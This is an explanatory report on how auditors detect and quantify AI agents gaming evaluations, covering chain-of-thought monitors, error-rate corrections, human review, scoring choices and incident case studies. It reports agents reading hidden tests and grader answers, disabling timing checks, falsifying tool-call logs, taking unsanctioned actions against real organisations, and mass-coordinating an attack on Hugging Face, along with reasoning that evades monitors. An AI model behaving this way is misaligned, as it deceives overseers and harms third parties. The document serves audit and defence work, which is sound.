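According to The Decoder, AISI detected cheating attempts in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs and 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, without full access to either model's reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose raw reasoning AISI could read, the figure was 12.6%. The monitor could therefore find many cases without full access to the reasoning. The similar rates do not prove that it was equally good at catching all three models, because we don't know how often each one really cheated.

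When the reasoning did discuss the rules, the agent did not always follow them. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular programming interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. A monitor should therefore check what the agent did next before treating such a passage as reassuring.

AISI's models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, whereas Ghosh's agents mentioned the special case in every final report on a gamed run. This may be because Ghosh's agents were reporting on a short program with one obvious exception, while AISI's had carried out long series of actions under rules about which systems they could attack. An agent that believes an action was permitted has little reason to mention it when asked about cheating. It may be more useful to ask factual questions, such as which systems the agent connected to, and compare the answers with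 the log.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models trained on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. Monitors often missed the resulting gaming because the models either wrote reasoning that appeared to comply with the task or reduced it to short, uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence. Training can also make cheating easier to detect. In one of Baker and colleagues' training experiments, an unchanged monitor that read only the chain of thought became better at catching cheating as training continued, because the agent began to cheat more openly.

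*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour in frontier models, and reports that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If reasoning reveals less in future, insiders who can read it will have less of an advantage over outside auditors, but this will not improve the auditors' monitors.

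### Why the estimates differ

The comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | Recall with and without the text | Text hidden | How researchers identified gamed runs | Agents told to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on OpenAI's training runs | 95% and 60% | Reasoning | Text search for two exploits | No |
| GPT-5 on MALT | 87% with reasoning where available; little change without | Reasoning | Human review of runs found through scores, keywords and language models | No |
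| GPT-5.4 on Terminal Wrench | 62% and 44% | All of the agent's messages | Language-model labels with manual spot checks | Yes |
| Small encoders on Terminal Wrench | 83% and 23% | All of the agent's messages | The same labels | Yes |

A stronger monitor can detect more from the actions alone, which helps explain why GPT-4o and the small encoder lost so much detection without the text. But monitor strength cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 lost more detection than GPT-5 despite being newer. GPT-5.4 also had more of the text hidden from it, whereas METR hid only the reasoning, so its monitor could still read the agent's other messages.

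The measured loss also depends on how researchers found the gamed runs. A text search for an exploit finds only runs with evidence in the output, and a search for anomalous scores is more likely to find gaming that worked. Datasets built this way would rarely include gaming that only the reasoning could reveal, so the measured loss may be too small. For Terminal Wrench, it may instead be too large. If the model that labelled the runs relied on the agents' descriptions of what they were doing, a monitor that reads the same descriptions will match the labels more often.

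Telling agents to game a task probably also exaggerates how much their text helps detection, because an agent told to cheat has little reason to hide it. AISI's agents were not told to cheat, and their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

A simple formula shows how two of these factors interact. Let m be the share of gamed runs in which the reasoning reveals the gaming, r the monitor's recall on those runs when it reads the reasoning, and a its recall from actions alone. If a is the same whether or not the reasoning is revealing, then

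loss of recall = m × (r − a)

Baker and colleagues' overall figures would fit an m of 1, an r of 95% and an a of 60%, which gives a loss of 35 points. If the same monitor read runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning showed some sign of cheating in 60% of the cases that AISI caught, the loss would be 21 points (0.6 × 35). For Opus 4.7, which had reasoning in only 13% of cases, the loss would be at most about 5 points. A better action-only monitor also reduces the loss. With an a of 87%, the loss would be 8 points even if the reasoning always revealed the gaming.

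These numbers come from different tasks and monitors, so they are only an illustration. Even when hiding the reasoning reduces detection very little, an action-only monitor can miss many gamed runs, as in the Opus 4.7 example, where it misses 40% of them.

### Measuring the loss for a particular monitor

Because the loss varies so much, an auditor who plans to rely on an action-only monitor should measure the loss on runs similar to the ones under review. One option is to give impossible tasks to an open-weight agent whose reasoning is visible. Runs that pass the impossible tasks can serve as examples of gaming, and honest passes on the ordinary versions as the comparison. The auditor then removes the reasoning from both groups but keeps any messages that would be available in the real audit. Finally, the auditor compares detection with and without the reasoning, resetting the threshold so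 that the false-positive rate is the same in both cases. The result may not apply to a commercial agent that games tasks differently or writes about it less.

The test needs a fair number of gamed runs. Suppose a monitor is tested on 200 gamed runs, and hiding the reasoning makes it miss 28 that it had caught and catch 8 that it had missed. Recall falls by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16, ignoring uncertainty in the thresholds. With only 45 gamed runs, as in METR's comparison, the same proportions would give an interval of about −2 to 22. The auditor could not then tell whether access to the reasoning had made no difference or had raised recall by about 20 percentage points.

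## From flagged runs to an estimated rate and a corrected score

An auditor usually wants to know how many runs the agent gamed and what score it would have earned without gaming. Estimating both from a detector's flags takes some arithmetic and a lot of human review.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agent games 50 of 1,000 runs, and the auditor's detector has a true-positive rate of 44% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the rates for GPT-5.4 when it read runs with the agent's text blanked. The detector flags 22 of the gamed runs and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 32% of its flags are right. With the same false-positive rate, a detector that catches 87% of gamed runs, as GPT-5 did on METR's dataset, flags about 44 gamed runs and 48 honest ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

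Flags are worth even less when gaming is rarer:

| Gamed runs out of 1,000 | True-positive rate | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 22 | 47.5 | 32% |
| 50 | 87% | 43.5 | 47.5 | 48% |
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 | 49.5 | 8% |
| 10 | 87% | 8.7 | 49.5 | 15% |

Real base rates vary at least this much. CAISI found disabled checks in 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, while METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) puts cheating at 16% or more of apparent successes on tasks that take people over 8 hours.

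When 1% of runs are gamed, a lower false-positive rate helps more than a higher true-positive rate. If the weaker detector flagged only 1% of honest runs and still caught 44% of gamed ones, 31% of the runs it flagged would be gamed, about twice the share for the stronger detector at a 5% false-positive rate.

A flag that is right 8% of the time still helps a reviewer choose what to read, because they will find gamed runs eight times as fast as by picking at random. But the raw number of flags is a poor measure of an agent's behaviour, because this detector would flag about 50 out of 1,000 runs by an agent that never gamed anything.

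### Correcting the flagged share

If the auditor knows the detector's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the base rate. Let F be the share of runs that the detector flags, TPR and FPR its true- and false-positive rates, and g the share of runs that are gamed. The flags come partly from gamed runs and partly from honest ones:

F = TPR × g + FPR × (1 − g) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × g

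Solving for g gives

g = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first example, the detector flags 69.5 runs out of 1,000, or 6.95%. The formula gives (0.0695 − 0.05) / (0.44 − 0.05) = 0.0195 / 0.39 = 5%, the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models used as judges.

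The estimated rate is much less precise than it looks. Even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in 1,000 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%. If the auditor instead measured the error rates on 100 gamed and 200 honest runs, the interval would widen to about −3.5% to 13.5%, so the data would be compatible with no gaming.

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate. Labelling ten times as many honest runs would narrow the interval to between 0.2% and 9.8%, while labelling ten times as many gamed runs would hardly narrow it. When gaming is rare, auditors therefore need more examples of honest work than of gaming.

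The correction fails for very rare events. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, warns that at a rate near one in a thousand, almost any false-positive rate produces more false positives than true cases. It therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by an earlier screening stage, about 78% of which were true cases. An auditor could do the same with runs that match a keyword rule, but would then have to estimate separately how much gaming the rule missed.

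Runs on the same task also tend to share a loophole, so 1,000 runs on 50 tasks contain less information than 1,000 runs each on a different task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem when comparing reviews of 82 scientific papers. It resamples whole papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time varying the judge's error rates and recalculating the corrected rate. The spread of the results gives the interval. An auditor can resample whole tasks in the same way.

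### When the error rates come from other runs

The formula works only if the detector makes errors on the audited runs as often as it did on the labelled ones. Suppose the auditor still assumes rates of 44% and 5%, but they are wrong:

| What is different about the audited runs | Flagged share | Estimated rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.95% | 5% | 5% |
| The detector catches only 15% of the gaming | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5% |
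| The detector catches 87% of the gaming | 9.1% | 10.5% | 5% |
| The detector flags 8% of honest runs | 9.8% | 12.3% | 5% |
| It flags 8% of honest runs, and nobody gamed | 8% | 7.7% | 0% |

The case in the second row could easily arise if agents in the labelled runs searched for the grader, while the audited agent copied solutions using ordinary file commands. The case in the last row is more worrying because the auditor would accuse an honest agent. A monitor tested on bug fixes might well flag more honest runs on hacking puzzles, which themselves involve looking for hidden information.

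The same problem arises when an auditor uses one set of error rates to compare several agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the rates this way assumes the judge treats every model's output alike. If the monitor flags one agent more often because of its style, the corrected rate will count those extra flags as gaming.

Mislabelled runs can also distort the estimate. METR's MALT dataset includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but nobody checked by hand, and an estimated 6% of their labels are wrong. If all the mislabelled runs were gamed, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 87% would appear to flag 9.9% of honest runs. In an audit where 5% of runs were gamed, the detector would flag 9.1% of all runs, and the formula would put the gaming rate at −1.1%. METR avoided this problem by testing its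 monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

An auditor can conclude little from a flagged share of zero unless they know that the detector can catch the gaming in question. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language-model judges of transaction agents, describes a case in which the judge reported no defects. Without separate human data, that result puts no limit on the true defect rate.

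The remedy is to measure the error rates on a random sample of the runs under audit, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends for harmful online content. People have to label that sample.

### Estimating missed cases from two detectors

An auditor with two detectors can use the overlap between the runs they flag to estimate how many gamed runs both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

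The encoder study by Belenky and colleagues offers a rare check on the method, because the number of gamed runs is known. Of 167 gamed runs, the encoder that read the agent's text caught 143, the one trained only on actions caught 74, and both caught 67. The first encoder therefore caught 67 of the second one's 74 runs, or 91%. If it caught 91% of all gamed runs, the total would be

143 / (67/74) = 143 × 74 / 67 ≈ 158

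This estimate is nine too low, which is a large error relative to the number of runs missed. The two encoders found 150 different runs between them, so the estimate implies that they missed 8, when they missed 17.

This standard formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, assumes that being caught once does not affect the chance of being caught again, as Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017) explain in *On the estimation of population size*. Detectors of gaming rarely meet that assumption, because a conspicuous case is easy for both to catch. If the two encoders had caught runs independently, they would have had about 63 in common. The four extra shared runs halved the estimate of how many gamed runs both had missed.

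*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures the same effect in detectors of AI-written pages. Two detectors both wrongly flagged 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But their misses on AI-written text were correlated (0.27 on one test set and 0.18 on another), which biases the estimated share of AI-written pages downwards. The study leaves out a third detector because it came from the same developer as one of the others and made similar errors. An auditor should likewise avoid pairing monitors that use the same model or prompt.

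Detectors that catch different kinds of gaming can make the estimate too high. Held-out tests mostly catch hard-coded answers, while log searches mostly catch copied ones. If each finds 20 gamed runs and they share only one, the formula gives 400, even if the true total is 50. With a third detector, we can model some of the dependence, though *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) points out that different sources of dependence are usually impossible to tell apart.

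People also have to confirm the flags before the calculation. Adding the action-trained encoder's 43 extra false alarms to its 74 correct flags would have raised the estimate from 158 to 250.

### Human review

People should review flagged runs to decide which are gamed, rather than relying on the monitor alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs, and how several people then check those runs and settle any changes to the scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in total. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. Ideally, the reviewers have no stake in the score, and one named person settles disagreements.

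Reviewers need written rules for borderline cases, preferably before they see any results. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, provide a good example. They audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench, in which the agent has to find a secret string. Their rules separate actions that look almost identical:

| Counts as cheating | Does not count |
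|---|---|
| Searching the web for the puzzle's published solution | Searching for a general technique, such as "RSA padding oracle attack" |
| Reading a file called `/flag` on the agent's own machine | Sending the same command to the target server as part of an attack |
| Reading the evaluation's configuration files | Reopening a file that holds the agent's own earlier output |

A language model judged each transcript, and a pattern search then looked for signs of gaming that the judge had missed, which happened mainly in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The judge reconsidered any disagreements, and a human reviewer settled those that remained. A run counted as clean whenever the judge and the pattern search both cleared it. The reviewer spot-checked verdicts of medium confidence, but Kouremetis and colleagues describe no random check of the runs that both methods cleared, so gaming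 that neither could recognise would have been counted as clean.

At least two people should label each run without seeing each other's labels, the monitor's score or the model's name. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs in one queue also helps keep reviewers from assuming that every run involved gaming. They can judge the agent's actions first, then look at the result to decide whether any gaming affected it.

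Simple agreement between reviewers is misleading when gaming is rare. Suppose two reviewers each label the same 200 runs. Both call 10 gamed and 180 honest, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 95% of runs, but since each labels only 7.5% as gamed, they would agree on about 86% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, which here is (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = 0.64. They disagreed on half of the 20 runs that at least one of them called gamed, so the rules for those cases probably need work.

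### Checking runs that nothing flagged

Random checks of unflagged runs are the most reliable way to estimate what a detector missed, because they do not depend on error rates from other data. Suppose the weaker detector flags 70 of 1,000 runs and reviewers confirm that 22 of them are gamed. The reviewers then read a random 200 of the 930 unflagged runs and find that six, or 3%, are gamed. At that rate, about 28 of the 930 would be gamed, for a total of about 50 gamed runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 32 to 82. The estimated base rate is therefore 5%, with a range of about 3% to 8%.

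Even if the reviewers had found no gamed runs among the 200, the detector could still have missed some. The reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged runs were gamed, which could be up to 14 runs.

The auditor can also draw one random sample from all the runs and use the detector to adjust for luck in the draw. Suppose reviewers find that 4% of 300 sampled runs are gamed. The detector flagged 5% of those 300 but 7% of the rest, so gamed runs are probably underrepresented in the sample. One adjustment adds a fraction of the two-point difference to the reviewers' figure. With a fraction of 0.3, the estimate becomes 4% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.6%. The auditor chooses the fraction that makes the estimate most precise, which is near zero if the detector is no better than chance.

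To correct a score, the auditor needs only the number of gamed passes. Suppose the agent passed 600 of the 1,000 runs. Eighteen of the 22 confirmed cases and five of the six from the random sample were passes. The estimated number of gamed passes is 18 + (5/200 × 930), or about 41. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 60% to 55.9%. Uncertainty about missed cases gives a range of about 53% to 57%. The auditor has to decide separately whether gamed passes should count as failures.

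### Three ways to score a gamed run

An auditor can count gamed runs as failures, discard them or count them as successes. The choice matters most when gaming is concentrated in the hardest tasks, as a small invented example shows. An agent passes 80% of its attempts at two-hour tasks without gaming any. It makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 15 are honest passes, 20 are gamed passes and 25 are honest failures. A logistic curve through the two pass rates gives these time horizons:

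| Gamed runs count as | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6.4 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 9.1 hours |
| Successes | 35 of 60 (58%) | 31 hours |

The last estimate is about twice the length of the longest task. When the agent passes more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which depends on the curve's exact slope.

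In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those runs and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

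The choice also changes how the model compares with others. A score of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

Counting gamed runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved those tasks honestly. This suits an auditor who wants to credit only honest solutions. The resulting score can be far too low as an estimate of ability, because agents also game tasks they can solve. It can also be too high if the auditor missed some gaming.

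Discarding the flagged runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is unlikely if it games mostly when a task is hard, or if only some tasks have loopholes. For METR, discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks that were important for the estimate.

Counting the runs as successes assumes either that the agent would have passed anyway or that the loophole was a fair way to do the task. The second assumption is sometimes reasonable, for example when the instructions allowed the method and the task's author had not thought of it, but it makes no sense when the model has read the expected answer.

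Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same puzzles again with an instruction to solve them legitimately, which allows a rough test of these assumptions. The table shows three of the models they tested. The first three columns of scores come from the runs without that instruction, and the discarded runs include failed attempts to cheat.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating as success | Clean passes when told not to cheat |
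|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 23 (35%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 23 (9%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 23 (9%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |

Counting cheating as failure greatly understated what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 could do, but it gave the right answer for Haiku 4.5. No fixed rule would have worked for all three models, and discarding the cheating runs was wrong for each. The figures are noisy because they come from single attempts at each puzzle. With a stricter warning, Opus 4.8 made only 14 clean passes, which might be chance or excessive caution. Still, an auditor will learn more about the agent's ability by rerunning the tasks with clear rules or a closed loophole than by rescoring the old runs.

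METR endorsed none of its three estimates because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Two of the estimates also exceeded 16 hours, the point above which METR considers measurements on that task set unreliable. METR relied instead on the model's results on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. These suggested that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

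Harder tasks solve part of this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR had a new task set with checkable answers, on which public models reached up to 27 hours. But evaluators must still decide how to score gamed runs on longer tasks.

### What an audit report should state

Published gaming rates are often impossible to compare. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of passes on their Cybench puzzles when the prompt had no rule against it. They cite two earlier audits of the same benchmark. CAISI's audit found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and Meerkat's found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The three studies used different models, instructions and definitions of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted web search but still counted a search for a published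 solution as cheating. They also labelled a pass as cheated if the agent tried to cheat at any point, even if the attempt failed and it then solved the puzzle properly.

A reader therefore needs the definition, the agent's exact instructions and tools, and the auditor's access. The report should say whether its rate refers to all runs or only to passes, and whether it includes failed attempts. It should also state how the auditor chose the runs and how many logs were missing.

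The counts matter more than the final percentage. For the example above, a report could say:

The monitor flagged 70 of 1,000 runs. Two reviewers, working separately, found gaming in 22 of them and in 6 of 200 randomly chosen unflagged runs. We estimate that the agent gamed 5% of all runs (95% interval 3% to 8%). The agent scored 60.0% with gamed passes included, 55.9% with them counted as failures, and 58.8% with all gamed runs discarded.

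If the auditor used the correction formula instead of random checks, the report should give the detector's error rates, the number of labelled runs used to estimate them, and the models and kinds of gaming those runs covered. It should also state the monitor's model, prompt and threshold, since a change to any of them could change the rate.

Intervals are especially important when a report ranks models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the counts behind AISI's results. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 of 475. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 6, so these runs do not show which model attempts to cheat more often.

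## Which signals exposed known incidents

Tests on labelled runs show how well a detector works on gaming that someone has already found, but not what makes people suspicious in the first place. Published incidents are better evidence of that, although many accounts describe what the agent did in detail and include little about how anyone noticed.

### METR's tests of o3

In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found gaming in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 gamed every run. METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

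The rates depend on some debatable decisions about what to count as gaming. In one task, o3 often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. No answers were stored, but METR counted these runs as gaming. METR left out another task because it couldn't tell whether the agent had broken a rule to raise its score or had forgotten the rule.

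As described earlier, high scores were the first signal on RE-Bench. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious outputs for staff to check.

The code was often enough to confirm the gaming. For example, o3 had to write a fast kernel, and the grader would compare the kernel's output with a correct answer. Its code searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already calculated, and returned that answer. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. A comment in the code described the shortcut. METR says cases like this are easy to recognise, but others require careful reading and knowledge of the task.

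o3's reasoning added little to what its output already showed. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR had a classifier search the reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious examples and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning discussed gaming, but it closely resembled what o3 had already written in its output.

METR also gathered evidence about o3's intent without reading its reasoning. After o3 had planned to game the kernel task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then tested different instructions on a task about speeding up model training, with 20 runs for each. In the results Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to game 80% of the runs with the original prompt and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The difference is only three runs and could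 be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem, so o3 was probably not just misunderstanding what METR wanted.

Someone outside METR got a similar result by rerunning RE-Bench's training task, in a one-week project published by the training organisation BlueDot. A language-model judge found gaming in all 10 of o3's runs, but in only 3 of 10 when the prompt threatened disqualification for cheating. Both samples are small.

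METR's o4-mini monitor missed a run with a changed clock. Comparing the run's score with the GPU's minimum running time might well have caught it, so it helps to check scores as well as logs. METR does not say which signal led its staff to that run.

### The Frontier Risk Report and MirrorCode

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. This work is the source of the earlier figure that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours.

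In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the benchmark. The agent tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software.

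The 80% includes failed attempts by one model on one benchmark, while the 16% covers only apparent successes. Scores do not reveal failed attempts, so a person or program must have examined what the agent did or wrote. METR does not say in its summary what first drew attention to these runs or whether anyone needed the reasoning to recognise the gaming. An agent has to run commands to search testing software, so a complete action log would probably have been enough.

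Epoch AI describes the released version as resistant to cheating. Agents have no access to the internet or the original code, and Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

Held-out tests would not expose an agent that obtained the original program, because a copy would pass them all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that did this on a similar task. It was supposed to recreate a software package, but it exploited a vulnerability in the testing interface, found the original and copied it into its submission. An auditor could compare a submission with the original code, but a close match would not prove that the agent copied it during the run. The model might have reproduced the code from memory, since Epoch AI warns that models have probably seen many of MirrorCode's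 original programs in training. The action log could help distinguish the two.

### Security alerts at AISI

AISI describes an agent's unusually persistent attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity task that AISI had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

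The only signal AISI mentions is the alert, which came from the agent's actions. AISI does not say whether staff had already noticed anything odd, how they confirmed what had happened, whether they needed the agent's reasoning, or which model was involved. Because the attempt failed, the score would not have revealed it.

The Tor traffic alert mentioned earlier exposed a separate incident on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the tests within an hour, then used automated scans and expert reviewers to examine all 122 runs of the evaluation. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

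The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and no system monitored the agents as they worked. AISI found activity in 10 runs only because it reviewed the rest of the logs after that one alert.

Misconfigured prompts explain part of what happened. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could establish what the agents did, but not exactly when they understood that they were acting in the real world.

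### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they started leaving messages for one another in a shared system for installing software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this system as a message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

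METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected the incident, so the following timeline relies mainly on the two companies' own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know that the board existed |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents made the package system unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt the system, which also erased the board, and resumed the tests |
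| By 13 July | Hugging Face's security monitoring flagged a break-in | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It did not yet know which model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials | OpenAI realised that its agents had carried out the attack |

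OpenAI therefore had its first warning nearly two months before it understood what was happening. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. The companies made the connection four days later, when Hugging Face said it had already revoked the credentials OpenAI was asking about.

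Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack without the agents' reasoning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped sort its security records, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Other language models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Commercial models refused to process the material because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Auditors of cybersecurity tests may face the same refusals and should have a suitable model ready.

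The reasoning mattered more for understanding the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account, in which the company inferred from the recorded actions that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so submitting the flags would have worked.

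Hugging Face was right that the attack was an attempt to cheat, but it seems to have misidentified the agents' main goal. That goal is not entirely settled, because OpenAI, which also had the reasoning, describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

The agents' messages, as well as their raw reasoning, gave evidence of motive. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of the messages discussed the scorer directly. An auditor who had the messages but not the reasoning might have reached much the same conclusion as METR. The reasoning added evidence about what individual agents knew. For example, METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

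Scores might have provided a warning if the agents had submitted the flags. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, so a sudden series of passes on them would have been suspicious. But many agents kept working because they thought the flags would not be enough, and a large share of the runs ended abruptly on 12 July. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so we don't know whether the scores showed anything unusual.

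A monitor that read the model's reasoning might have caught the activity sooner. OpenAI had such monitors but was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the incident, and had already used what it learned to improve the monitor in its review. OpenAI could also have acted sooner on what its staff saw in May.

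The incident also showed that auditors cannot fully trust action logs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified at least one tool call, so the log showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the logs. However, METR's automated search missed some known cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and made little effort to disguise their reasoning. An auditor without access to that reasoning needs records that the agent cannot alter, such as Hugging Face's own security logs.

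METR had exceptional access, with two of its staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spending six days at OpenAI. They still had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR warns that this model made mistakes and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

### Incidents by first signal

The table adds three cases from earlier sections: Sakana's kernels, the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard and the retrieval of known fixes in SWE-bench Pro.

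| Incident | First known signal | What confirmed it | Was reasoning needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on RE-Bench | Unusually high scores | People read the runs and code | No; it largely repeated the output |
| Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode | Not stated | Not stated | Not known |
| Impossible cyber task in the UK | Security alert | Not stated | Not for the alert |
| UK cyber tests, July 2026 | Unusual outgoing traffic | Staff read the agent's activity | Not for the alert |
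| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unusual patterns in Hugging Face's security records | Logs of the agents' actions | No, but it changed the account of the motive |
| Sakana's kernels | Not recorded, though some published speed-ups were extreme | An outsider examined the kernels | No |
| Pilot on Terminal-Bench 2 | A search of the action logs, as far as is known | 415 of 429 runs read the hidden tests | No |
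| Known fixes in SWE-bench Pro | An automated review of runs, as far as is known | Scores fell when the loopholes were closed | Not for the reruns |

People found, or could have found, seven of these eight incidents without reading the model's reasoning. Whether this is also true of MirrorCode is unclear, because METR's summary does not describe how the gaming was found.

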